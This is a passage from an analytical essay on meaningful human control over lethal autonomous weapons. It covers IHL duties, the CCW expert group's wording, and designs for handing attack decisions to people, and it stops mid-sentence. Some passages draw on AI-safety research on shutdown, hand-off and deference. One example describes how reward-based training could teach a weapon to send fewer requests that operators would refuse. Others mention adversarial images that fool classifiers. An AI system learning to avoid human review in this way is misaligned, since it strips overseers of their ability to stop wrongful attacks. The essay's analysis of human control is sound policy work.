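# Meaningful human control and decision hand-off as limits on lethal autonomous weapons

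## Autonomous weapons and the points at which a person can decide

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without a person acting at that moment. Such weapons predate the current argument about artificial intelligence. In 1979 the US military fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored to the deep ocean floor and designed to detect submarines by sound and, in a war, release a torpedo at a hostile one. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, also counts the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s, which have a mode in which they fire on aircraft and missiles unless an operator stops them (*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, 2021).

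Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), warns that these limits are weakening as militaries add AI to targeting, build swarms and widen the range of targets.

Much of the debate about limits is about *meaningful human control*, the demand that people have real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. Nobody has settled what that requires. One proposal is to build weapons, and the groups of machines they work in, around *human decision points*, which are steps in an attack that the system cannot take until a person has decided. Passing the decision from machine to person is called a *hand-off*.

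States discuss limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty through which they ban or restrict particular weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group") has done the detailed work. After three years of negotiation, it adopted a report on 4 September 2026 that is not legally binding. In November, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the member states agreed to spend two years elaborating an international instrument. They chose the verb "elaborate" because some of them objected to "negotiate".

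### The steps of an attack

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the process from first sensor contact to strike. Lists of its steps vary, but these six cover the whole process: detect, identify, select, judge lawfulness, engage, and assess. Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy radar mounted on a truck.

Detection happens when a sensor registers that something is there. People decide where to search and for how long, and machines have done the detecting for decades. Work recounts that by the late 1950s the American SAGE air-defence network was turning reports from scattered radars into tracks for its operators. When a weapon will later pick its own target, the search area is one of the few things a person still controls, although choosing it looks like a clerical matter.

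An operator might identify the object by studying a video feed and concluding that it is a truck carrying a radar. A machine compares its sensor readings with stored *target profiles*, which might include a vehicle's shape, its heat or radar signature, or its speed. If no profile matches, the weapon does not attack. A match can still be wrong, and how often this happens depends on the target. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to share an enemy submarine's sonar signature, whereas a utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks much like the trucks of fleeing civilians.

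Selection means choosing which target to attack, or which to attack first. A person can do this by marking a single vehicle on a screen, or software can do it by ranking the objects it has identified and choosing the highest-ranked one. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on selection and the firing that follows.

Before an attack, someone has to judge whether it is lawful. Software can check conditions that people wrote down beforehand, such as whether a truck is inside the permitted area or the permitted time has run out. It is much harder to write rules for judging whether a crew is trying to surrender, or whether destroying a radar is worth the risk to the family next door.

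Engagement includes aiming, timing, steering and detonation, and machines took over some of these tasks early. By May 1943, the American "Fido" torpedo was homing in on the sound of German submarines. A person's role is to order the attack and, if the weapon allows it, call it off.

The next step is to assess whether the strike worked, whether it hit anything else, and whether there should be another. Some ships' guns use their own radar to check whether an incoming missile is still flying, and fire again if it is. A munition that blows up with its target cannot check the result, so somebody else has to. If a weapon can strike many times, assessment also gives a person a chance to stop it before the next target.

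### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), places three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks.

- *Distinction*: they may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Fighters who are surrendering, wounded or sick are also off limits.
- *Proportionality*: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage they anticipate.
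- *Precautions*: they must take feasible care to spare civilians, by verifying the target and choosing suitable weapons, and must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

A person applying these rules with a rifle or a guided bomb usually has a particular target in view, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC reasons that the user must therefore judge in advance every possible strike across the area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes on the ground. This judgement is possible only with tight limits on targets, place and time.

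How tight the limits on an autonomous weapon need to be depends on how quickly a target's legal status can change. A tank remains a military objective wherever it goes, but the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A commander who correctly judged the bus to be a military objective when activating the weapon could be wrong by the time of the strike. People change status even faster, and a sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a weapon to surrender from one about to shoulder it.

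The ICRC's reasoning assumes that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, which some lawyers dispute. If the attack began only when the machine selected its target, nobody could make the legal judgement at the start of the attack. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that states agree that IHL applies to these weapons but disagree about how. Turkey, for example, told the expert group on its last day that references to human control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

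The law also requires a decision well before a weapon is used. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer assesses the weapon's normal and expected use. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited, is unlawful no matter who fires it. The ICRC would include in this class any weapon whose workings are so opaque that users cannot predict or explain what it will do.

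A review cannot settle whether a particular strike is lawful, and its conclusions may no longer hold if software changes after approval. Article 36 also binds only the states that joined the protocol. Turkey has not joined, and said it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The United States has not joined either, but has its own testing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a change in how a system operates, for example through machine learning, means it must be tested again.

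### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role refer to a machine's loop of sensing and acting. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives their standard meanings. With a person *in the loop*, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for human input. With a person *on the loop*, it runs by itself while someone monitors it and can intervene. With a person *out of the loop*, it runs by itself and nobody can intervene.

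These labels are useful for a single task but unreliable for a whole weapon. For example, a pilot launches a "fire-and-forget" missile at a chosen aircraft, and the missile then steers itself. The US Department of Defense classifies it as "in the loop" because a person selected the target. After launch, though, the pilot may have no way to stop it, which would leave the pilot out of the loop for engagement. Scharre and Horowitz themselves held that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task.

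The problem is worse when a person sets only the type of target, hours ahead. Suppose an officer loads a profile for truck-mounted radars at 6:00, marks an area on the map and authorises attacks until noon. At 11:40, a munition finds a matching truck and attacks it. The officer decided on a class of objects, an area and a period, but nobody decided to attack this particular truck. A defender of the system could accurately say that a person was in the loop, and a critic could accurately say the opposite.

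The term "on the loop" can also suggest more control than a supervisor has. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a supervised automatic mode, for attacks that come too fast for a person to respond. In such an attack, a supervisor may be able to stop the second burst of fire but probably not the first.

The CBU-105, an American weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, can be classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the definition. It is a bomb casing that glides to a group of vehicles and scatters 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. Work explains that the Pentagon considers the weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The ICRC lists sensor-fuzed munitions, the family that includes the CBU-105, among autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and the ICRC agree on what the person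 and the machine each do, but disagree about whether choosing a group of vehicles counts as choosing a target.

Some work suggests a simpler test based on whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the person first chooses the target or the specific group, and autonomous if it finds a target after the person activates it. By this test, the officer's case involves an autonomous weapon, and the classification doesn't rely on the concept of a loop. The test leaves open how loosely a "group" can be defined.

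### The wording of paragraph 25

The expert group had to make the same distinction in words that every member state could accept. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) sets out paragraph 25 of the September report, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari also points out that the wording leaves much unresolved, including which parts of a sensor network belong to the weapon.

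The group's chair called this a "working characterization" and read two understandings into the record before the group adopted the report by consensus. One is that whether a system fits the characterization depends on what it can do, not what it was designed for. On a plain reading, paragraph 25 covers a gun with an automatic mode even when its crew fire it by hand.

The other concerns targets that people fix beforehand. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, had already provided that a human operator setting the target's parameters does not by itself exclude a system from the characterisation. The chair then distinguished a specific group that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A system that chooses within a class stays inside the characterisation. The munition in the case of the officer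 and the radar truck is therefore an autonomous weapon, however carefully the officer drew the box.

### Three systems compared

A ship's close-in defence gun, a loitering munition that circles an area searching for radars, and a drone that finishes its approach after losing its radio link can all strike without a person acting at that moment. They differ in which steps a person has already taken. In the table, the gun is in automatic mode, and the drone's operator had picked the target before the link failed.

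| Step | Ship's close-in gun | Radar-seeking loitering munition | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Gun's radar | Munition's receiver, within a set area | Operator, through the camera |
| Identify | Gun, from speed and course | Munition, by matching radar signals to a stored list | Operator |
| Select | Gun | Munition | Operator |
| Judge lawfulness | Crew, on switching to automatic | Commander, before launch, for every radar it might find | Operator, before the link fails |
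| Engage | Gun, though the crew can stop it | Munition; a person can stop it only over a working data link | Drone, with no one able to stop it |
| Assess | Gun's radar, then the crew | Other sensors, afterwards | Other sensors, afterwards |

The gun performs most of the steps by itself, but it worries lawyers least because its targets are missiles seconds from impact, and little else at sea moves like one. The crew's main decision is when to switch on the automatic mode. Friendly aircraft nearby are the main hazard, so Work stresses that supervised air defences such as Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control.

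With the loitering munition, the last human decision and the strike may be far apart in time and distance. Radars on a battlefield are usually military by nature, which lowers the risk of hitting something civilian, but the risk still grows as the search expands. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a comparable weapon for hunting missile launchers, which could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles. Work reports that it passed its tests, but defence officials declined to field it because they feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or flying time increased. A data link to an operator could have eased this concern, but it would have added cost and created a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

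Both sides in the war in Ukraine have fitted drones with software of the third kind, because jamming so often cuts the radio link. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that only lock on to a target a person has defined, so it excludes these drones as long as the operator has chosen the target. They also fit the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons. But the operator can no longer call off the attack if a child walks into the frame or the soldiers raise their hands. Another drone could look identical from the outside but have software that is also allowed to look for a different vehicle once the first has driven off. That drone selects its own target, so it belongs with the loitering munition.

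The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from *decision support systems*, which list or rank targets for a person who decides whether to attack. In practice, that person may give the decision little thought. The same program can become part of an autonomous weapon if it is connected directly to an armed drone and no person has to approve each target. The program and drone together can then identify, select and engage targets. Requiring a person's approval again restores the human decision point.

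A person can therefore decide at several points: when a state reviews a new weapon, when an officer defines the target type and sets the area where the weapon may strike, when someone activates the system, when it has found a particular object, and in the last seconds before impact. Existing weapons already leave some of these decisions to machines, which is widely accepted for the ship's gun but has caused considerable alarm in other cases. Which of these decisions must stay with a person, and what would that prevent?

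## How a system is designed to hand decisions to a person

Engineers can involve a person in the decision to attack in four main ways. The person can approve each attack, set limits before the weapon starts, or have a set time to stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. The system can also work alone until some condition makes it hand the decision to the person. These designs differ most in what happens when the person doesn't respond.

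### Four designs

*Approval of each attack* requires a person to decide just before engagement. Suppose a drone finds a truck that matches its profile for a mobile radar. It sends the operator an image, a location and the name of the profile, then circles. Only the operator's approval unlocks the weapon. If no answer comes, the drone does not attack, and it flies home when its fuel runs low. The approval must also expire. Otherwise, an approval given at 11:40, when the truck stood alone on a road, would still unlock the weapon at 11:45, when the truck may be parked beside a clinic.

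With *bounded delegation*, the person decides before launch. An officer fixes the target types, area, duration and number of attacks, and the munition acts alone within those bounds. In its 2025 rolling text, the GGE on LAWS listed the same four limits and added that a system should not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, even through learning during the mission. A munition that finds no radars in its area, for example, should not widen the area on its own. Nobody expects to answer questions during the mission, so the munition continues until it reaches a limit and then stops. A flying munition needs a built-in way to stop, and the rolling text mentions self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms.

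The limits on time and area depend on each other. Work describes an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s, the TASM, which flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. A ship making 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so the search circle covers about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the missile might meet some other ship anywhere in a circle four times as large.

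With a *veto window*, the attack goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, whereas an approval system waits for the supervisor's consent. The system selects the truck, warns the supervisor that it will attack in 20 seconds, and counts down. The screen may show the same image and the same two buttons as the one used for approvals. Air defences in automatic mode work similarly, but the speed of the incoming missile determines the length of the window.

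In a *hand-off on a trigger*, the system acts alone until something unusual happens. The trigger might be low confidence in an identification, a lost radio link, or a change in the surroundings, such as a crowd near the truck. The system suspends the attack, moves to a holding position if it can, and reports what has changed. A person then decides whether to continue the attack. The designers have to choose separately what the system does if no answer comes, and for a lost link they have to choose in advance, because the system can't reach anyone. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Work quotes, required weapons that could not finish an attack in the intended time to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input", though a weapon without a data link can only terminate the engagement.

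*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one way to set when image-labeling software hands a case to a person. Developers first test the software on images whose correct labels they know. They use its errors to work out how to give each new image a short list of labels that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the list has a single label, the software keeps the case. Otherwise it passes the image to a human expert suited to it. In a weapon, a list containing only "radar truck" would let an attack proceed, while "radar truck or water tanker" would send the image to an operator. The 95% figure holds only if the new images resemble the test images, which an enemy can try to prevent by disguising vehicles.

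An army can combine these designs. For example, a munition might search for and attack radars within fixed bounds, but hand the decision to an operator whenever it detects people near a radar.

### When nobody answers

An operator may fail to answer because they are injured, busy, unsure or cut off by jamming. The weapon usually cannot tell these cases apart, so a single setting has to determine what it does whenever no answer comes.

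Suppose a system proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 would be wrongful, and operators leave one request in ten unanswered, whatever the target. On average, 98 lawful attacks and 2 wrongful ones get no answer. If the system stops when it gets no answer, the army forgoes the 98 lawful attacks, but if it continues, the 2 wrongful ones go ahead.

A veto window, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, suits close-in defence better than a hunt for vehicles. The main reason is that an army may find a parked truck again the next day, whereas a ship's crew gets no second chance at an incoming missile.

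An enemy can also change these numbers by jamming. If jamming cuts off every request, the "stop" setting prevents all 980 lawful attacks, which gives the enemy a reason to jam. The "continue" setting keeps the weapon working but removes the person's veto and whatever protection it gave civilians, so all 20 wrongful attacks go through.

Even stopping a weapon can be dangerous, because a drone that switches off in the air will fall on whatever is below it, and a missile in flight will still come down somewhere. The designers need to specify a safe way of stopping as well as the command to stop.

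### Hand-off as a general form of shutdown

AI safety researchers have met the same problem in designing ways to shut AI systems down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, one of which concerns "generalizable shutdown and handoff methods". Shutting a machine down could mean that it stops controlling its surroundings, but this would be very unsafe for a moving car or an aircraft. People usually want the machine to pass control safely to a person or another system. The paper therefore treats shutdown as a special case of hand-off.

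One proposal defines a safe shutdown as reaching a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. For a loitering munition, this might mean flying at a safe height, away from houses, with enough fuel to return. The same proposal would use other AI systems as cheap stand-ins for the person in early tests, though these will not show how a tired operator behaves.

Critch and Krueger found little technical work on hand-off methods that would work across different kinds of machines. They warned that success in a simple case could give false confidence. A car hands control to one driver, but an automated air-traffic system would have to hand it to several controllers, who would then need to coordinate. Some situations may also be too complex for people to take over responsibly.

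A related research direction is *deference*, where a system leaves certain decisions to people even when its own estimate favours a different choice. Critch and Krueger compare this to a doctor who needs a patient's consent for an anaesthetic and must accept a refusal, even if the doctor is confident the patient is wrong. But they note that a system running a city's electrical grid could cause deaths by obeying one person's order to shut it down.

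Their discussion of hand-off covers cars, aircraft and office software, but not weapons. Elsewhere they set aside the risks of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and briefly consider a war between AI systems, in which developers might recall systems that were being used violently. Their account of what a hand-off has to achieve is useful here, but it does not establish whether a hand-off can work during an attack.

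### A rule for when to hand off

Critch and Krueger's main example of a working method is Electric Elves, a program that scheduled meetings and ordered meals for researchers at the University of Southern California for six months. Its designers modelled how good each party's decision was likely to be, how likely a person was to reply at a given time, and how much harm a delay would cause. A simpler rule uses only the quality of the decisions and the harm from delay.

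Let *p* be the machine's chance of wrongly attacking, and *q* the person's chance of wrongly approving the same attack. Let *L* be the loss from a wrongful attack and *d* the cost of the delay, measured in the same units. If the machine acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it hands off, the expected loss is *qL* + *d*. Handing off is better when *pL* is greater than *qL* + *d*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

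*p* > *q* + *d*/*L*

Suppose *q* is 0.01, *d* is 5 and *L* is 1,000. The threshold is 0.01 + 5/1,000 = 0.015, so the machine should hand off when its chance of error exceeds 1.5%. Handing off has an expected loss of 15. If the machine's chance of error is 3%, acting alone has an expected loss of 30, so it should hand off. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss of acting alone falls to 10, and the machine should make the decision itself.

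The threshold depends heavily on *L*, the value someone assigns to a wrongful attack. It rises to 6% if *L* is only 100 and falls to 1.05% if *L* is 10,000, but it never falls below *q*. Under this rule, a machine that makes fewer errors than the person would never hand off a decision, however terrible the error. Anyone who thinks a person should decide for moral reasons, and not only to reduce errors, needs a different rule.

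The rule also assumes that the person replies. If the person replies with probability *r*, and the system continues when there is no reply, the threshold becomes *q* + *d*/(*rL*). With the same numbers, a 50% chance of a reply raises the threshold from 1.5% to 2%. A 10% chance raises it to 6%, because most requests then take time and achieve nothing. If the system stops when there is no reply, the calculation must instead include the value the army loses when lawful attacks do not go ahead.

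Researchers working on *learning to defer* train software to choose whether to answer a case or pass it to an expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the field through papers from 2018 and 2020 and distinguishes it from abstention, where software declines to act without modelling who takes over. A system that defers usually needs to estimate the expert's errors as well as its own.

That estimate is hard to get because the cases that reach a person are the difficult ones. An operator who wrongly approves 1% of all attacks might wrongly approve 4% of the difficult ones, which would raise the threshold to 4.5%. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes search-and-rescue trials in which all the operators were experts. Their interventions sometimes helped the robots, but sometimes were unnecessary or made things worse.

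### When the machine's confidence is wrong

The machine cannot observe its true chance of error, so in practice the rule uses the machine's own estimate. This works if the estimate is *calibrated*. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines calibration to mean that predictions made with confidence *p* should be correct with probability *p*. For example, 99% of the identifications that a calibrated system reports with 99% confidence are right.

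The following table uses the threshold of 1.5%. Handing off always has an expected loss of 15.

| True chance of error | Chance the machine reports | What the rule does | Expected loss | Loss from the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Machine attacks | 10 | 10 |
| 3% | 3% | Hands off | 15 | 15 |
| 5% | 1% | Machine attacks | 50 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 4% | Hands off | 15 | 5 |

An underconfident machine wastes people's time, but the overconfident machine in the third row is more dangerous because the operator receives no request to decide. Over 1,000 such decisions, it would make about 50 wrongful attacks, compared with about 10 if a person had decided.

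Image-recognition software can be confidently wrong. Critch and Krueger cite a 2017 experiment in which researchers made a neural network misclassify 68% of a set of small pictures by changing a single pixel in each. Its average confidence in the wrong answer was 73%. Another team made a toy turtle that a standard classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. Both systems are old, but they show why handing decisions to a person when the software's confidence is low is a weak safeguard against an enemy who designs objects to fool the software.

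People can partly correct for bad confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone. They improved with practice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But the participants saw every case. If a weapon's confidence determines which cases it hands over, the operator never sees the cases it wrongly keeps.

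Learning from experience has a similar weakness. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* learns how accurate it is from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. After a strike, there may be no feedback if nobody can inspect the site. Designers can reduce their reliance on confidence by adding triggers that don't depend on it, such as requiring the weapon to hand off the decision whenever it detects a person within 100 metres of the target.

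### Teaching a robot when to request help

A robot can also learn when to hand off. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated missions in tunnels to train software to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. These predictions play roughly the same role as *p* and *q*. The system sent most of its alerts when the robot was likely to stay stuck, especially when help was likely to work.

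Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the objects it detected, so they could not watch it constantly. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts, and one with alerts from a fixed rule. Under the fixed rule, the robot sent an alert if it moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10 seconds.

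The learned system sent an average of 10.7 alerts per session, against 17.0 for the fixed rule, and the robot explored 678 square metres, against 596. With the learned system, 63% of alerts led to useful help, compared with 47% under the fixed rule, and participants reported a lower workload. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions.

This is good evidence that well-timed requests can save attention without making a team less effective. It transfers poorly to weapons, though, because of how the training measured success. Jiang and colleagues rewarded the software when help led to newly explored ground and penalised it when help led to none. If a developer trained a weapon in the same way and counted destroyed targets as progress, the training would penalise every request that an operator refused. The weapon would learn to send fewer requests in the cases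 where people tend to refuse. To avoid this, the developer would have to count a correct refusal as a success, which requires knowing afterwards that it was correct.

### Groups of machines

Jiang and colleagues studied one robot and left for future work how to handle several robots that need one person's attention at the same time. Armed forces are already moving towards such groups. *GURU* (2026) describes tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a single commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes with communications offline. In later field studies, one person supervised 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly passed an overload threshold.

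People who control large groups of robots often steer the group as a whole. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) describes a study in which 31 people guided simulated robots on a tablet. They tapped areas that the robots should avoid and swiped near trapped robots to free them, but did not choose each robot's path. A similar weapon interface might let an operator close off a street to a whole swarm with one tap, but it would not by itself show the operator what each drone was about to attack.

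#### Who may request a decision

If every drone can send requests, 30 drones that see the same truck may send 30 requests. A coordinating program can merge these into one, but it can also filter out an important one. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025) proposes such a program for disaster response, in which a language model between the operator and the swarm interprets tasks, monitors the drones and makes recommendations. In an armed swarm, a program in this position would strongly influence which requests reached a person. One safeguard would be to let it combine duplicate requests but never delete one.

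Critch and Krueger consider a similar hierarchy, in which lower-level systems send questions upwards, as employees do to managers. They favour having people answer at most levels rather than only at the top, partly because laws and workplace rules already deal with responsibility in human hierarchies. They also warn that an institution might leave people out to gain speed or avoid accountability.

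#### What an approval covers

An approval can apply to one vehicle, one target or a whole group. Work defends group approval with the example of the CBU-105, whose 40 small munitions attack within seconds of release. Approving each strike separately would take 40 operators, each watching one munition, so Work argues that the decision to attack the group should be enough.

That argument is strongest when the targets are close together and the strikes are almost simultaneous. Suppose instead that an operator approves an attack on one radar truck, and two drones receive the approval. The first destroys the truck. The second arrives four minutes later, when medics are treating the crew, and still has permission to strike. The approval could expire for both drones after one strike, but if they lose contact with each other, the second won't receive the signal that the first has fired. Assigning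 the approval to only one drone solves this, but the operator must approve the attack again if the enemy shoots that drone down.

#### How the options disappear

Several programs can together leave a person with little to decide, even if none of them has permission to attack. In a hypothetical case, one program chooses where a swarm searches, and the swarm finds 60 vehicles. A second discards all but 12 as civilian or unimportant. A third ranks those 12 and forwards the top three. A fourth checks routes and fuel, and sends the operator one target, one weapon and one time. The operator can approve or refuse this attack, but cannot choose a better target that an earlier program removed.

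Small errors also add up. If each of the four programs has a 95% chance of keeping the best option, and their errors are independent, that option reaches the operator only about 81% of the time. An operator who sees only the final proposal cannot tell when the best option is missing.

The system could show which options it discarded and why, and let the operator reopen an earlier step. A commander could also approve the search area and the ranking criteria before the swarm starts. These measures help only if people notice that something is wrong. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on the use of swarms in emergencies, treats as an open question what such tools assume about an operator's ability to recognise that the system's picture of the situation has become inadequate.

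#### Stopping the group

Shutting down many machines at once may be unsafe even when shutting down one is safe. Critch and Krueger point out that a hospital can cope when one doctor takes a sick day, but not when all of them do. It can also be dangerous if only some machines stop. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not if the air traffic controllers have all gone on strike. Similarly, an armed drone in a swarm might keep flying after the drone that watches for civilians has shut down. A safe design would disarm the armed drone before shutting down the one that watches for civilians. Critch and Krueger described these problems but offered no research programme for solving them.

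### What a person needs to take over

A hand-off only helps if the person has enough time to make the decision. If a drone flying towards a target at 30 metres per second sends a request from 900 metres away, the operator has 30 seconds. The signals might take 2 seconds, understanding the situation 10 and checking a second camera another 10, which leaves 8 seconds for the decision. If the request comes at 300 metres, the operator has only 10 seconds, which is enough to press a button but not to understand the situation or check a second camera. A drone that can circle while it waits avoids this deadline.

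The person also needs information that the machine may not have. Work argues that anyone who authorises an attack must know how the weapon is expected to perform, what the target is, and whether civilians are present. An operator who takes over mid-mission has missed what came before, so the hand-off request should include what the system has done, what triggered the request, and what its sensors cannot detect.

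The display has to make this understandable under pressure. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for understandable interfaces and for training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, participants struggled to divide their attention between the robot and their other task. They judged whether the robot needed help mostly by visible signs, such as slowing down or going over the same ground again. A drone that has mistaken a water tanker for a radar truck gives no such sign, because it still flies steadily. A large "94%" beside the approval button could encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

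Finally, the operator needs a real alternative to approving an attack. The operator should be able to refuse, wait, request a view from another angle or choose a different weapon, and the system must be able to carry out each order. If a drone requests approval when it no longer has enough fuel to return, refusing may mean letting it crash in a village while armed. The system has to hand over the decision while the drone still has enough fuel to return.

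## The case for keeping a person in control of every use of force

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person to decide whether to use force, even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. Some argue that killing people by machine wrongs them even when they are lawful targets. Others worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, or hold that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement.

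### Where the phrase came from

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned systems. The note described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without that authorisation, and that this would be legal if the software properly assessed the rules of war. Yet in March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

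Both statements can hold only if "human control" means very little. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was an attempt to give the words more content. Article 36 is a British group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, and it called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group pointed out that someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so setting limits cannot be enough. It listed these requirements:

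- *Information*: the operator and the planners know about the target area, why the system suggested this target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and later.
- *Action*: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability*: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The requirement of action seems to exclude a veto window, in which an attack goes ahead because nobody stopped it.

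In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, similarly told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. That November, Article 36 (2013) asked CCW delegates at what point control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

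UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people had soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control", which made it unclear what they wanted to control. Under the shorter phrase, a government can claim meaningful control over its weapon *systems* if it tests them well and trains their crews, even if nobody considers any particular attack. Article 36 (2015) kept to the stricter meaning and told British members of parliament that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

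### The argument from dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro published an influential version of this argument in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012, and Heyns made a similar one in a report to the Human Rights Council in 2013. In outline:

1. Killing a person is wrong unless someone has judged that there is good enough reason for that person to die.
2. A machine cannot make this judgement. It can match sensor readings to a profile, but it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one.
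3. When an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, no person makes the judgement either.
4. Killing people with autonomous weapons therefore wrongs them, even if they are lawful targets.

Asaro based his argument on the right to due process. Even if a computer could reach the same verdicts as a judge, a defendant would still be entitled to have a person hear the case. Asaro argued that armies and states similarly have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes life-and-death decisions as a power that only humans have held until now.

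Heyns asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if it saved lives on average. Better software does not answer this argument, because the argument does not depend on machines making errors.

A person can also spare someone they could lawfully kill. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell wrote afterwards that a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. An autonomous weapon set to attack anyone who matched its profile of an enemy soldier would have fired on him.

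Critics reply that people have for centuries used weapons without considering each person they kill. Gunners who shell a map reference 20 kilometres away know almost nothing about the people there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, most modern warfare violates it, with or without autonomous weapons. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey, who opposes these weapons, warned in 2019 against basing the case on dignity alone.

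Supporters answer that whoever chose a shell's target judged that the people at that place, at that moment, were worth attacking. Nobody makes this judgement with a landmine, so supporters accept that landmines are comparable to autonomous weapons. The ICRC calls mines that a victim sets off rudimentary autonomous weapons, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. But these bans give the dignity argument only limited support, since those states acted mainly because mines kill civilians and soldiers alike.

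The answer about shells is also weaker in some cases. An army may shell a crossroads at intervals through the night, hoping somebody is using it. Nobody has judged anything about the victims except that they are on a road. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon against a trench after watching enemy soldiers occupy it all day has thought more about the people it will kill. The dignity argument therefore counts against careless killing with any weapon, and is strongest against autonomous weapons that search for people nobody has observed.

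A munition that selects a tank by itself will usually kill the crew, and the first premise applies to them as much as to infantry. Someone who would ban only weapons aimed at people therefore needs a reason to treat the crew differently. One possible reason is that the target profile describes a tank, so nobody has reduced a human being to a set of sensor readings, though that difference might not matter much to the crew.

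### The argument from responsibility

In a 2007 article, also called "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asked who should answer for it when there is no pilot:

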